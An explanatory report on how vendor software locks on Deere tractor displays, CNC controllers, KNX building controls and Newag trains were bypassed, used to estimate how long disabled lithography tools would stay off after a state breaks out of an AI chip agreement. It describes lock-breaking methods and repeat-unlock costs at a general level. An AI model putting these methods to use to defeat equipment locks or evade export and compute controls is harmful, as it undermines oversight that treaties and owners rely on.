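# Bypassing vendor software locks on tractors, machine tools and other industrial equipment

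## How makers lock machines and what it takes to unlock them

A vendor lock is software or electronics that lets a manufacturer control how a machine is repaired, moved or used after it has been sold. Tractors, lathes and trains have these locks. Makers fit them to keep repair work with their own dealers, to sell features separately or to comply with export law. Owners, repairers, thieves and sanctioned states have bypassed some of them.

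The lock with the most at stake is the one on lithography tools, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with deep ultraviolet (DUV) or extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Advanced chip plants depend on these tools. Suppose several states agree to limit the production of AI chips, and one later breaks out, meaning it leaves the agreement and uses its declared plants for production the agreement forbade. If the toolmaker then disabled the tools in those plants, how long would they stay disabled after this breakout?

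How long a shut-off of chipmaking machines would last matters to people drafting international agreements on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lets chip production continue so that the world can benefit from the chips, which leaves the parties with working plants. It considers shutting AI chips off to lengthen the time a breakout takes, but concludes that the gain is not clearly worth the drawbacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes inspectors, cameras and employee interviews inside chip plants, which might reveal a breakout but could not by themselves stop one. Shutting off the plants' machines would give other states time to respond if it lasted two years, but would be close to worthless if it lasted two weeks.

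There is no public record of a state unlocking a lithography tool that its maker had disabled, but there are records of tractors, machine tools and trains being unlocked. In all these cases, the holder keeps the machine in a building the maker cannot enter and can work on it for as long as the money lasts. The comparison is good for the lock itself but weaker for what comes afterwards, because an unlocked tractor works normally, whereas a lithography tool still needs continual measurement, adjustment and spare parts to print anything useful.

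### Five kinds of lock

A controller is the computer built into a machine that runs its motors, valves or tools, and firmware is the software stored in it. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Amended Complaint* (2025), a large Deere tractor or combine can have more than 20 controllers, and Deere's farm machines in the United States contain 6.3 million in total. When a function runs through a controller, the maker can program the firmware to check a condition and stop the function if the condition isn't met.

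Dealer-only diagnostic software is the mildest kind of lock, since the tractor often runs until something breaks. Deere's full repair program, Service ADVISOR, connects to the tractor by cable or radio. Technicians use it to read and clear fault codes, calibrate controllers, and download from a Deere server the "payload files" that go onto a new or wiped controller. They cannot change these files or read their source code. Bosch, Cojali and Texa sell rival tools, but these cannot reprogram Deere controllers, so the job requires Deere's own program. Until the company settled an antitrust suit in July 2026, as the law firm Paul, Weiss reported, it licensed the full program only to dealers. Anyone else was left with a half-finished repair or a machine in "limp mode", the common name for an emissions-related shutdown. The FTC settlement now requires Deere to let owners clear that shutdown.

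iFixit's *How Parts Pairing Kills Independent Repair* explains that many components store a serial number digitally. With pairing, a controller can compare that number with the expected one and refuse or restrict a part that is physically sound. The complaint describes pairing on Deere machines as reprogramming, needed when someone replaces a controller and, in some cases, its associated sensors and valves. JLG, which sells a replacement Deere engine controller, warns buyers that the unit arrives unprogrammed and that they must take the engine's serial number to a Deere dealer. The obstacle there is missing software rather than a failed serial-number check.

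A third family of locks withholds functions until the customer buys a licence. Siemens uses such locks on its controls for CNC machine tools, which are computer-controlled machines that cut metal to precise shapes. Siemens' *Web License Manager* (2020) describes how the company uses its own database to generate a key from the licence numbers and the hardware's serial number, which the customer then enters at the controller. Without a valid key, the option stays unavailable. Because the key includes the serial number, it is tied to one piece of hardware, although the customer can archive copies anywhere, according to Siemens' *Sinumerik License Key*. Some licences are also subject to an export permit, including one that Heidenhain, a German maker of machine controls, lists for coordinated motion in more than four axes.

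Movement locks use a sensor in the machine to check whether it is still where the maker delivered it. The Japanese builders' trade association, JMTBA, warns in its notice *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024) that a relocation detector will prohibit operation after a move or after vibration above a set limit. A person must then approve the restart. At the American builder Haas, an owner photographs the building, the machine and its serial plate with a phone app, and staff review the pictures, typically within one business day, before the distributor can pass on an unlock code. If the review fails, the company's export compliance team takes over.

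Remote shut-off, the fifth kind, takes three forms, which fail in different ways. A maker may send a command, which requires a connection that the holder can cut. It may put the shut-off into an update, which the holder can decline to install if willing to go without the rest of the update. Or it may design the machine to stop unless the maker renews a permission, so that the maker can shut it down by doing nothing. ASML, the Dutch firm that is the only maker of EUV tools, can force a shut-off through servicing and updates, according to the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, which relies on anonymous sources.

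### Local checks and withheld functions

Where a lock's decision happens is a better predictor of how long the lock will last than its purpose. A local check runs entirely inside the machine, so the holder can study it and defeat it by altering it. A withheld function is something the machine needs that only the maker has, such as a server's answer, calibration data or a signed update. The holder then has no check to alter and must obtain the missing thing or rebuild it.

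Computer scientists who study software protection call the person holding the device the "man at the end". Basile, De Sutter and colleagues (2023), in *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach*, assume that this attacker fully controls the device and can run the software under any analysis tool. The defender can put protections only in the software itself or on a remote server. Protections in the software, such as scrambling the code or detecting analysis tools, delay attackers and raise their costs. Cryptographers have devised stronger techniques, but these slow programs by orders of magnitude and so are rarely practical. On this account, an attacker with more money will get through a check that runs on the device sooner.

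A relocation detector is mostly a local check rather than a withheld function, even though only the maker has the unlock code. The machine already has the motors, drives and motion software it needs to cut metal, and the code only satisfies a test. Someone who removes the test doesn't need the code. The same is true of a licence key when the controller already contains the software for the paid option. JLG's blank engine controller is the opposite case, because it lacks something the machine needs to work.

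A lock that depends on the maker's server can be weaker than it looks. If the machine only waits for the server's approval, its firmware enforces the wait, and altered firmware can skip it. The lock is stronger when the server's reply contains data the machine uses, such as a correction table for its particular optics. Even then, getting a copy of the data may be much easier than recreating it, since a dealer's laptop, a former employee or a sister machine in a friendly country may have one.

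Makers can also withhold service, though people who know lithography disagree about how strong a lock this is. 王 (2026), in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued in November 2026 that his company's tools would not necessarily stop if it left its Chinese customers' plants. Fouquet said others would immediately step in under another brand, as had already happened with some other makers' equipment, and ASML would lose "control" of its machines. Fouquet was opposing a proposed American ban on such servicing, which would cost ASML business, and was discussing tools left without service, a less severe restriction than disabling them. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, are more doubtful about what a company that has an EUV tool can do alone. They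 argue that having the tool does not mean knowing how its subsystems work together or being able to maintain it. Thousands of interdependent processes must stay within tolerances often smaller than an atom, and small errors in alignment, temperature or cleanliness reduce the share of usable chips. Both views could be right if Fouquet means only that the tools would keep running, while Gilli and colleagues are asking whether they could produce chips competitively.

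### Signed firmware and keys held in hardware

Signed firmware makes a local check harder to alter. The maker uses a secret key to compute a signature for each firmware file, and the controller uses the matching public key to verify the signature before installing or starting the file. Verification fails if even one bit has changed. Forging a signature is infeasible if the maker chose a sound method and kept its key secret, so someone who has the machine cannot edit the firmware and load it back.

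The machine itself verifies the firmware's signature, so this is one more local check. Holders try to get past it without breaking the cryptography. They look for a mistake in firmware the maker signed, try to disturb the chip while it verifies, or replace the controller with their own. Replacing the controller is realistic on many lathes, but on a lithography tool it would mean replacing software that ASML puts at "millions of lines of code", as quoted by TNW (2024).

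Signing also withholds a function as a side effect, because only the maker can issue new files that an unmodified controller will accept. A holder who has left the controllers intact can therefore get corrections only from the maker.

The other technique stores keys in a chip designed to resist reading. The maker can use such a key to encrypt the firmware, so that the holder cannot easily read the code, let alone find the mistake in it. Laboratories that certify these chips rate how much effort it would take to break them, following guidance such as *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The guidance lists attacks such as opening the package and inferring keys from power consumption. It allows about three person-months for testing a new chip at a demanding level of evaluation, though a state could devote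 a hundred times that effort to an attack.

How the maker distributes the keys may matter more than how well each chip hides them. Anyone who extracts a key shared by every machine has it for all of them. Unique keys have to be extracted from each machine separately, though the second attempt will go faster.

### What counts as unlocking

Claims that somebody "cracked" a machine run together three results of very different difficulty.

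- **One machine runs once.** Someone has shown that the lock can fail. The machine may stop again at the next restart, and the method may have ruined parts.
- **A whole fleet runs.** Every machine of the type starts and works, and ordinary technicians can do the unlocking without its inventors in the room.
- **A fleet runs at full performance for years.** The machines keep their original accuracy and output through wear, breakdowns and part changes, with no help from the maker.

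A farmer at harvest time may need only one machine to run once. A state in a breakout needs at least a running fleet. Whether it also needs full performance depends on how many chips it wants and how much waste it can tolerate, and a government can accept losses that would bankrupt a company. Local checks mainly make it harder to get one machine or a fleet running. Withheld functions such as calibration, parts and expertise mostly affect whether the machines reach full performance, though a missing program can prevent even a single start.

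### First break and repeat cost

The first break is the first time anyone defeats a given lock. The repeat cost is the time and money needed to free each further machine. Security evaluators make the same distinction. *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (2020) separates the phase in which attackers develop an attack on devices in their own laboratory from the phase in which they use it on other devices. ENISA calls these phases identification and exploitation, and assumes that identification produces a script that a different person can follow during exploitation.

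For a fleet of *n* identical machines, with first break *F* and repeat cost *r*, the total effort is

*F* + (*n* − 1) × *r*.

In an invented example, ten engineers need six months to unlock the first of 100 machines in the plants, so *F* is 60 person-months. If all the machines share one secret, each further machine might take a person-day. The other 99 then need about 5 person-months, which the ten engineers finish in two weeks. If every machine has its own key and each key takes a person-month to extract, the other 99 need 99 person-months, or almost ten more months for the same team.

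A state need not keep the same team, and with fifty trained people it could do the 99 extractions in about two months. The extractions are easy to divide among many people because each machine is a separate job with known steps. Spending more shortens this stage more reliably than it shortens the first break, which is hard to divide because nobody knows beforehand which approach will work.

ENISA's scoring reflects how much it matters to a defender whether an attack is easy to repeat. A chip earns 5 points for resistance if an attack takes more than a month in the identification phase, and 8 if it takes that long in the exploitation phase. A stolen master key common to all devices reduces the exploitation score to zero. According to the guidance, its assumption that scripts are freely shared is a worst case, because rival criminals may keep methods to themselves. The assumption is close to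 the truth for a government unlocking its own plants.

The formula does not cover keeping the machines at full performance for years, because that work never ends. If each of the 100 machines needed half a person-month of expert adjustment every quarter, the plants would need about seventeen full-time specialists for as long as they ran. This would be possible only if that many specialists existed.

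### What different kinds of evidence can show

Laboratory break-ins show most clearly what kind of weakness let researchers past a lock, and sometimes how long it took to find. They usually go no further than one machine on a bench. They also make locks in general look weaker than they are, because researchers choose their targets and seldom publish failures. Commissioned unlocking, mainly represented by the Newag trains in Poland, is closer to what a state would do, because a client pays people to get particular machines back in service. One such case can show that a small team succeeded under those conditions, but it can't establish what is typical.

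Market and court records provide evidence of what it costs to repeat an unlock. When a repairer offers to unlock machines for anyone at a fixed price, that price is a rough ceiling on the repairer's cost per unlock. It is almost no help in estimating the cost of the first break, which someone may have made years earlier or avoided by copying a dealer's software.

Export-control documents show which locks makers fitted and what regulators expected of them, but not whether the locks worked. Field traces, such as a restricted machine tool found in a sanctioned factory, can prove that a machine reached a place where the maker did not want it. It is harder to establish how it got there, because someone may have broken the lock, persuaded the maker to issue a code, or bought a machine that never had a lock. Wartime shut-offs are the only direct evidence of whether makers will disable equipment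 they have sold and whether the command takes effect, but the accounts tend to come from parties to the conflict and to cover nothing after the day the machine stopped.

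## Laboratory break-ins: tractor displays and factory controllers

Much of the public evidence on breaking farm-machine locks in a laboratory comes from one man, an Australian living in Asia who works under the name Sick Codes. He has presented his work on John Deere twice at DEF CON, a yearly hacking conference in Las Vegas. His 2021 talk covered flaws in Deere's web systems, and in 2022 he showed that he had taken over the touchscreen displays in Deere's cabs.

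### Deere's web systems, 2021

*Being “root” on two Agriculture Companies (in Good Faith)* (Sick Codes, 2021) names ten researchers, including Sick Codes, who worked unpaid for six months on the online systems of Deere and its rival Case. They gained access to staff email addresses, customers' names and the sign-on keys for the Operations Center, Deere's online service for managing farm data. Sick Codes told the security company Malwarebytes that fewer than ten people had needed only two days to get almost complete control of the Operations Center.

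People disagreed about how serious this was. Deere said at the time that the claimed exploits gave no access to customer accounts, dealer accounts or sensitive personal information, according to Fierce Sensors' *Sick Codes jailbreaks tractor at DefCon in right-to-repair move*. Root (2021), in *Farm equipment security at DEF CON 29*, wrote that the flaws opened a way to control multi-ton machines directly. Sick Codes told a commenter on his site that none of the bugs were in the machines. He had a reason to play them down, because the commenter was accusing him of closing off repair workarounds, but his published list supports him, since every entry is a website or an online server.

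Deere and Case fixed everything on the list. A maker can repair its own server once for all customers without their consent, but a flaw inside a machine remains until whoever holds the machine accepts an update. So a state that hoped to steal a withheld function, such as calibration data, from a toolmaker's servers would do best to act before the shut-off, when the maker was not yet watching for theft.

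Some farmers disliked the fixes, and one emailed Sick Codes to tell him he was ruining things for them. Sick Codes told WIRED that he then decided to prove to farmers they could take control of their own devices.

### The displays, 2022

He had never been inside a tractor. In The Record's *Q & A*, he said he had bought a display on eBay for about $7,000. Deere uses one general-purpose display per generation across its tractors, combines and other harvesters. The display is a good target because a weakness found in one unit is likely to exist in many machines. He later collected displays from numerous generations before concentrating on a few models, including the 2630 and the widely used 4240.

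The first obstacle was that after several restarts, a display went into a maintenance mode and refused to do anything more until a dealer had attended to it. In Pluralistic's *This weekend, I watched a hacker jailbreak a John Deere tractor live*, Cory Doctorow, a writer who watched from the front row, reports that the display checked for a dealer locally, by looking for something in its own storage that anyone able to write to that storage could put there. Sick Codes restored the display to its factory settings without Deere's assistance, using software he had downloaded through the company's official program and help from a man in Brazil.

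Dealer status gave him more than 1.5 gigabytes of logs meant to help authorised technicians diagnose faults. Doctorow took the same 1.5 gigabytes to be data that the display was trying to send to Deere. According to WIRED, the logs also led him to a second weakness, which was open to a timing attack, one that works only if the attacker acts at exactly the right moment. To exploit it, he had to solder directly onto the circuit board. He estimated that he removed and replaced the memory chip about 15 times, and he accidentally broke several units. The final attack took two minutes to give him root access, meaning complete control of the display's operating system. He used it to run a farm-themed version of Doom, a shooting game from the 1990s.

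He got in mostly because protections were missing. TechRadar's *Even John Deere tractors aren't safe from jailbreaking and hacker attacks* quotes him as saying that "nothing's encrypted or checksummed properly", and he also said that all the firmware's code ran with root privileges. A checksum is a number calculated from a file that changes if the file does, so without a proper one the display could not detect that someone had altered its software. By his account, he faced neither signed firmware nor well-hidden keys, both of which would have made his work harder, so the months he spent show how long one patient person took to break a weak lock.

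Deere had this weakness even though it said it had more than 300 product and information security professionals, and Sick Codes called it the leading company in agriculture on cybersecurity. In the abstract of a 2022 talk, Sick Codes said he had also broken into all four of Deere's telematics gateways, the units that connect machines to the company's servers, and obtained source code and complete file systems. Gateways matter for remote shut-off because a holder who controls one can decide which of the maker's commands reach the machine.

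### From a display to a working tractor

None of this unlocked a tractor. Hackaday (2022) pointed out within days that he had worked on display modules in a laboratory, and that it was unclear whether he had got into the tractor's "brain" or only its interface. The repair company iFixit was delighted by the demonstration but just as careful not to overstate it. iFixit's *Playing Doom on a John Deere (And Why It Matters)* compares it with the remote takeover of a Jeep Cherokee in 2015, which took Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek more than a year of research and testing with an actual Jeep. They only had to get past the car's internal security, whereas writing new software to run a combine would be a bigger job.

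According to John Deere's update notes, *Generation 4 Displays 22-2 Software*, an owner can use the display to update satellite receivers, add-on steering units and the controllers that set how much seed or fertiliser goes on a field. The engine controller is not on the list, and a dealer has to come and update the machine's own software with Service ADVISOR. Someone with root access to the display might therefore be able to tamper with guidance and attachments, if those controllers accept whatever the display sends, though nobody has shown this in public. Root access would not help a farmer with a blank engine controller, because the missing file is on Deere's server.

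iFixit's co-founder, Kyle Wiens, was more hopeful. He told a reporter for Tech Brew's *As John Deere digitizes, some experts worry about cyber risks* (2022) that if owners could write their own version of the diagnostic software and run it on the tractor, they would be "good to go". That is probably right, but writing it is most of the work. Farmers who wanted a repair had a shorter route in unofficial copies of the dealers' program, which may be one reason why nobody seems to have carried the display work further.

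Later work on a different product went beyond the display and reached the steering. *Talks & Presentations*, a page by f0rw4rd, lists research from 2025 on a steering kit made by FJ Dynamics, with flaws that affected more than 46,000 tractors and allowed outsiders to track and control them remotely. Felix Eberstaller and Bernhard Rader presented it at Black Hat, another security conference in Las Vegas. But they were studying what a stranger could do to a farmer, and the kit leaves the engine and its controllers as Deere or another maker built them.

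### Deere's reply and the question of a fix

Deere replied that Sick Codes had needed "invasive/persistent physical access", had taken a product apart and had reverse engineered its software. It said that no customer's or dealer's equipment, networks or data had been at risk. It added that any researcher with unrestricted physical access and enough time can eventually interfere with a device, and that no company is immune.

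This is a fair reassurance for farmers worried about remote attackers, but Deere was also conceding a lot about how long vendor locks can last, because every owner has physical access and time. It was in effect accepting the "man at the end" assumption.

Sick Codes doubted that Deere could fully patch the flaws without encrypting the whole disk, which he thought would mean a significant overhaul for new designs and was unlikely to reach equipment already in use. Disk encryption scrambles everything in a device's storage, so someone who removes the memory chip can neither read it nor make useful changes to it. This would have blocked much of what he did, but a display has to decrypt its storage every time it starts, so it must contain the key or have some way to get it. An attacker would therefore have to extract the key rather than just read the chip, and how much longer that takes depends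 on how well the maker has hidden the key.

Deere listed "important software security enhancements" among the bug fixes in its notes for the 2022 update 22-2 to the Generation 4 displays, which include the 4240. The notes contain no details or reference to Sick Codes, so it is impossible to tell whether the update blocked his method. Nobody seems to have publicly broken into either display since.

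Deere has also invited people to attack its tractors. In July 2022, a month before the DEF CON talk, it asked 20 college students to try (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022). The event has since become a nonprofit open to other manufacturers, and two dozen students took part in its fourth year (WGLT, *College students hacked into tractors. Manufacturers wanted them to do it*, 2025). The students connect to the electronics of real tractors, which is closer to a test of a whole machine than anything Sick Codes did. But they have only two days to hack, and the manufacturers are there to recruit staff and find holes they can close. Owners may also have less reason to hack their tractors now that Deere has settled with the FTC (Hawking, *John Deere’s Right-to-Repair Saga Is Finally Over*, 2026), though the settlement lasts only ten years.

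### Controllers for machine tools

Research on factory machines has been broader but shallower. Trend Micro's *揭露 CNC 工具機的資安盲點* describes how the security company and Celada, an Italian machine-tool distributor, attacked CNC controls from Haas, Okuma, Heidenhain and Fanuc, using both simulators and real machines. It lists 18 attacks, some of which use the same technique for different purposes. Fifteen worked against both Haas and Heidenhain, fourteen against Okuma and ten against Fanuc. On three of the four makes, the team could run its own code remotely.

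In one experiment, the team programmed a machine to cut a groove 5.05 mm deep, then changed only the controller's value for tool wear. The machine cut to 4.80 mm. Trend Micro warns that quality control may miss some defects of this size.

Trend Micro does not say how long the tests lasted. It contacted the first maker in November 2021 through a US government industrial security team, and says that all four makers responded in some way. Some improved their documentation or alerted the companies that use their controls in machines, while others patched flaws or added security features. The government team published advisories on Haas and Heidenhain.

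These scores are limited evidence about vendor locks, because none of the attacks removed a relocation detector or unlocked a paid option. Trend Micro tested what a criminal on the factory's network could do to the owner, whereas an owner trying to defeat a vendor lock is already inside the building and may have the operator's passwords. The team could change tool measurements on all four controls, but operators have to do that as tools wear, so this is no evidence that the maker's locks are weak. The ability to run one's own code is more relevant because it is often a first step towards altering a check, but the tests went no further than that step.

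The groove suggests that a maker with remote access could also disable a machine by leaving it running slightly wrong instead of stopping it. A holder would then have to discover the fault before fixing it, and would need independent measurements to be sure there were no others.

### A key recovered from a locked building

The laboratory case most like a remote shut-off comes from building controls. In October 2021, a German engineering firm that had lost control of a client's building asked the Austrian company Limes Security for help, according to Inside Lighting (2026). The building used KNX, a European standard for automating lights, blinds and heating. Attackers had got into the system and locked the owner out using a KNX security feature, a key that protects devices from reprogramming.

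A team led by Peter Panholzer and Felix Eberstaller retrieved the key from the memory of one of the dead devices, according to Dark Reading's *Lights Out*. With the key, the engineering firm reprogrammed the other devices and got the lights, shutters and motion detectors working again. The researchers say this saved more than €100,000 in replacement costs. The recovery went so well because the key was stored in memory unencrypted and every device used the same one, according to Eberstaller's slides, *House of Br1cks*.

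Nearly all the effort went into unlocking the first device. The holder had the equipment but no help from whoever had locked it, as would a state whose machines had been shut off by a toolmaker. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because building controllers are simple and these attackers used a feature they happened to find, with one key for the whole site. A toolmaker planning a shut-off years ahead could give each machine its own key, keep that key in a chip that resists reading, and leave out the factory reset that, according to Eberstaller, most comparable devices have.

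Poor protection can last a long time even when it is well known. Inside Lighting reported in July 2026 that the attacks were continuing and that there was still no software patch, because the weakness is part of the standard. Careful designs also fail, including secure boot, which verifies a device's firmware each time it starts. f0rw4rd wrote in the summary of a 2025 talk on secure boot that the most common weaknesses are in the implementation, not the concept.

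### Months for the first display, an hour for the next

Sick Codes turned to Deere's hardware after the 2021 fixes and presented the result in August 2022, so the first break took him a year at most. TechRadar says the project took a couple of months, and WIRED says many months. Neither reports how many hours he worked, and he probably wasn't working on it full time because he had other projects. By September 2022 he thought he could do it again in about an hour.

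If the first break took six months of full-time work, repeating it on another 99 displays, at an hour each, would add two and a half weeks for one person. He was also planning a small tool that needed no soldering, which would have shortened each repeat and let ordinary mechanics do it. The ratio of the time for the first break to the time for each repeat is more likely to carry over to other machines than either time alone, at least where every unit has the same flaw, as these displays do.

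A year is an upper limit only for breaking this lock. A state could put more people on a similar display and should expect to need less time, but a display with signed firmware and encrypted storage might have held him off indefinitely. He would then have had nothing to present, and failed attempts usually go unreported for that reason. Some of this selection happened within his own project, since he tried many generations of display and presented only a few. Manufacturers also withhold information. Deere set up a programme in 2021 to reward people who report flaws, but declined to tell Tech Brew how many reports it had processed.

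A lack of reported flaws is weak evidence that a machine is secure if outsiders have never examined it. Sick Codes said of Deere's competitors that "nobody's looked at them". Independent researchers are even less likely to have looked at lithography tools, which they can't buy on eBay. Cheap hardware contributed a lot to Sick Codes's success, because he could ruin one display and carry on with another. A state whose supplier had just left would have only the circuit boards in its machines and its stock of spares, and it would need some of those to keep its plants running.

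## A commissioned unlocking: the Newag trains in Poland

In 2022, a Polish railway workshop paid three hackers to restart passenger trains that had stopped working while it was servicing them. The trains were Impuls models, which the Polish company Newag builds in Nowy Sącz. The hackers had a deadline and no technical help from Newag.

### Trains that stopped in the workshop

Newag delivered eleven of these trains in 2017 to Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia. In June 2021 the railway invited bids for the overhaul each train needs after a million kilometres. Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), a white paper giving the company's side, lists three bidders: Newag, another repair works and Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), an independent workshop. SPS won with an offer of about $5.5 million, roughly $750,000 below Newag's, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate,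 but for trains* (2023), an account based on the hackers' first public talk. SPS signed the contract in September 2021 and had 60 working days for each train.

SPS took the first train apart, sent components to their manufacturers for checking and put it back together, following Newag's roughly 20,000 pages of maintenance manuals. In spring 2022 the reassembled train would not move. Its computer reported that it was ready to run, but the inverters, which feed the motors, supplied no voltage. The same thing happened with the second train. SPS then coupled a working train to one of the disabled ones to tow it, and the working train stopped too, for reasons the hackers had still not found by December 2023. Another Impuls failed after servicing at a different workshop, in Szczecin.

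In April 2022, both the railway and SPS asked Newag to quote for getting trains started. Newag replied in May that data from one train's recorder showed that someone had interfered with the train's software, and asked for the train to be sent to Nowy Sącz. SPS denied interfering and said the train had to stay where it was because SPS had applied for a court-appointed expert to inspect it. Newag said publicly that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the manuals did not mention one.

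By then the railway's six longest trains were out of service, and passengers were crowding into shorter ones. Each idle train cost SPS more than $1,000 a day in contractual penalties. The penalties eventually reached 2 million zloty (€462,000), according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023).

### Two months and one night

Someone at SPS typed "Polish hackers" into Google and found Dragon Sector, a group that had done well in hacking contests. Three members took the job: Michał Kowalczyk and Sergiusz Bazański, who had previously hacked Toshiba laptops, and Jakub Stępniewicz, who knew industrial automation. They had a train that would not move, two spare on-board computers and the computer manufacturer's software kit, but no documentation for the computers. The kit could load new software but not copy the software already installed.

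According to BadCyber, getting that copy took them a long time. One spare computer stopped responding when they loaded an older version of the software onto it, leaving them with one working spare. Eventually they found a debugging interface and read out the memory byte by byte. Good analysis programs for this kind of processor were scarce, so they had to improve an existing one before they could study the code.

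They then compared the memory of trains that ran with that of trains that should have run but didn't. This was slow because almost every train had a different version of the software and a different set of functions. They gradually identified values that were set in one train and zero in another. They could test their guesses at a desk, since the computer would work for a while outside the train before detecting that the rest was missing.

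After a month and a half, SPS told the team that the railway had decided to have Newag repair the trains and was expected to end SPS's contract within a week. The team had less than a day left when it found a combination of values that gave the train a chance of starting. Then a capacitor burned out in the last working spare computer. The team repaired it with parts from the other damaged computer, and by 2 a.m. had a computer configured to start the train. One member took it to the workshop by rail. The Impuls did not start at first because the team had forgotten one value. After they corrected it, the train started at 8:42 a.m., 48 minutes before a delegation from the railway was due, and SPS kept the contract.

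INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that the analysis took two months. The first break therefore took at most six person-months, and less if the three hackers also had other work. They were exceptionally skilled, so a state's ordinary engineers might have needed longer. The timing was also close. If the delegation had come a day earlier, Newag would probably have taken over the trains, and anyone studying the case later would have concluded that only the manufacturer could open the lock.

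### What the locks checked

The team had restarted a train without fully understanding why it had stopped. Finding out took several more months and hundreds of hours of work on software from dozens of trains.

The main lock was an idle timer. Notes from Poland reports that the first version locked a train after ten days without movement, which also disabled trains that operators had simply parked, and that workshop locations were added later. In the version that BadCyber describes, the code contained the GPS boundaries of several workshops, and a train that spent at least ten days inside one of them could no longer run. One set of coordinates marked a site in Bydgoszcz belonging to PESA, a rival train maker. Another marked a Newag works and had an extra condition, presumably so that someone could test the lock there. *Newag admits* (2024), rysiek's article for the Polish news site OKO.press,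 gives a threshold of 21 days for the trains it describes, and a later version had probably raised it. Makers fit similar movement locks to machine tools for export control, but the trains' owners had not been told about this lock.

The software contained other locks. Some trains used parts pairing and stopped when a workshop replaced a certain component. The code in another train made it "break down" after a million kilometres, when the overhaul falls due.

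One lock depended on the date. On 21 November 2022, a train that was not in any workshop reported a compressor failure, although mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor. Its code was written to report a failure if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. Whoever wrote it presumably meant any date from 21 November 2021, the month when the train was due for servicing. But because the code tests the day and month separately, all three conditions hold only at the end of November and December. The train had gone in for servicing early and came back in January 2022, so the lock did not trigger until that November. According to rysiek, the train locks itself twice a year and recovers on the first day of the next month.

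All of these checks were local, and in most cases the computer stored the locked state as a value in its settings memory, where the team could change it. Signed firmware alone would not have prevented this, because a signature on the program does not protect settings the program reads later.

The lock had a built-in release, a sequence of button presses in the cab and on the computer's screen. After the media reported that SPS had restarted a train, a software update removed the release. An owner who had refused the update would have kept the release, so anyone expecting a dispute with a maker has a reason to stop accepting updates early.

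One train also contained a device connected to a mobile-phone modem, and the on-board computer sent the train's lock status to this device. The team removed it and everything kept working. The device may have let someone check the lock remotely, but there is no public evidence that anyone used it to stop a train.

### From one train to twenty-nine

Word spread that SPS could restart these trains, and operators in Kraków, Szczecin, Opole, Warsaw and elsewhere turned out to have the same problem. The team eventually examined the software of 29 trains and found, in 24, functions that were missing from the official instructions. It wrote a tool to remove the locks so that it did not have to start over with each train.

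Differences between software versions limited how much work the tool could save. The team could not assume that a train had the same locks as the one before, so it would first have had to compare the train's software with the versions it already knew. Unlocking another train therefore probably took little work if the version was familiar and more if it was new, though nobody has published the hours per train. Lithography tools of one model may vary in the same way if their owners bought different options or installed updates at different times.

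Newag's own work gives some idea of how little time a repeat unlock can take. *We've not been trained for this* (2024), the abstract of a later Dragon Sector talk at the 38C3 hacker congress in Germany, mentions operators who told parliamentary hearings that they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train. Newag could do this in ten minutes. At that speed, one technician would unlock 24 trains in four hours.

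According to rysiek, the team left the date lock on one train in place, contrary to BadCyber's 2023 report that the tool had worked on every broken train. That lock checked the date instead of a stored value, so removing it would have required changing the program itself, and a train with changed software needs new certification before it may run on public tracks. This legal requirement stopped the team, but a government unlocking machines in its own factories could ignore such a rule.

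Because the team left the program alone, the locking code also stayed in the trains they restarted, where the same conditions could presumably trigger it again. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* reported in July 2025 that three more trains had locked up the month before. Newag first refused to unlock them, then gave in. So three years after the first break, some operators still depended on Newag to unlock trains, perhaps because the lawsuits had made them wary of hiring anyone else.

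### Newag's denial

Newag says it has never installed anything meant to cause breakdowns or to stop competitors servicing its trains. It argues that it had no motive, since servicing makes up about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage the reputation it relies on to sell new trains. It says the railway was at fault for choosing a workshop on price alone and never buying a licence for the control software, and SPS for hiring hackers instead of asking for a licence. It also accuses SPS of fitting unsuitable wheels and brake discs to other trains in the past.

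Newag describes the hacking as a danger to passengers. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reported in December 2023 that the company wanted the repaired trains withdrawn from service. Outsiders who alter a train's control software without the maker's test records could do harm, because the software affects safety, but the team had avoided altering it.

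The missing licence explains why SPS had no access to the software, but not why the software contained the coordinates of rival workshops. Newag has suggested that competitors tampered with the software. Its spokesman also told rysiek of a "theory" that the hackers' own changes had made the trains "go crazy". But SPS hired the hackers only after the trains had stopped. Newag's own calendar also shows that in June 2022 the railway reported faults in two trains it had not yet sent for overhaul. In its copyright suit, Newag now states that the hackers installed no modified software.

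Newag cites the copyright warnings on the drivers' screens as proof that the hackers knew they were breaking the law, but the warnings are also awkward for the company. From the available information, rysiek concludes that they appeared when a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days. This is the same condition the lock uses, although the screens and the locking code run on separate systems. When rysiek asked what triggered the warnings, Newag's spokesman said the company did not know because it had not written them.

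Poland's infrastructure ministry told parliament that the national computer emergency team had judged Dragon Sector's technical reports credible (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The evidence that the locks existed is strong. Prosecutors and the courts will have to determine who ordered them.

### The lawsuits and the inquiries

Newag has sued SPS and the individual hackers in two courts. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts* puts the claims at $1.7 million for copyright violations and unfair competition, and $1.36 million for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights. The copyright case opened on 28 August 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request for a closed trial.

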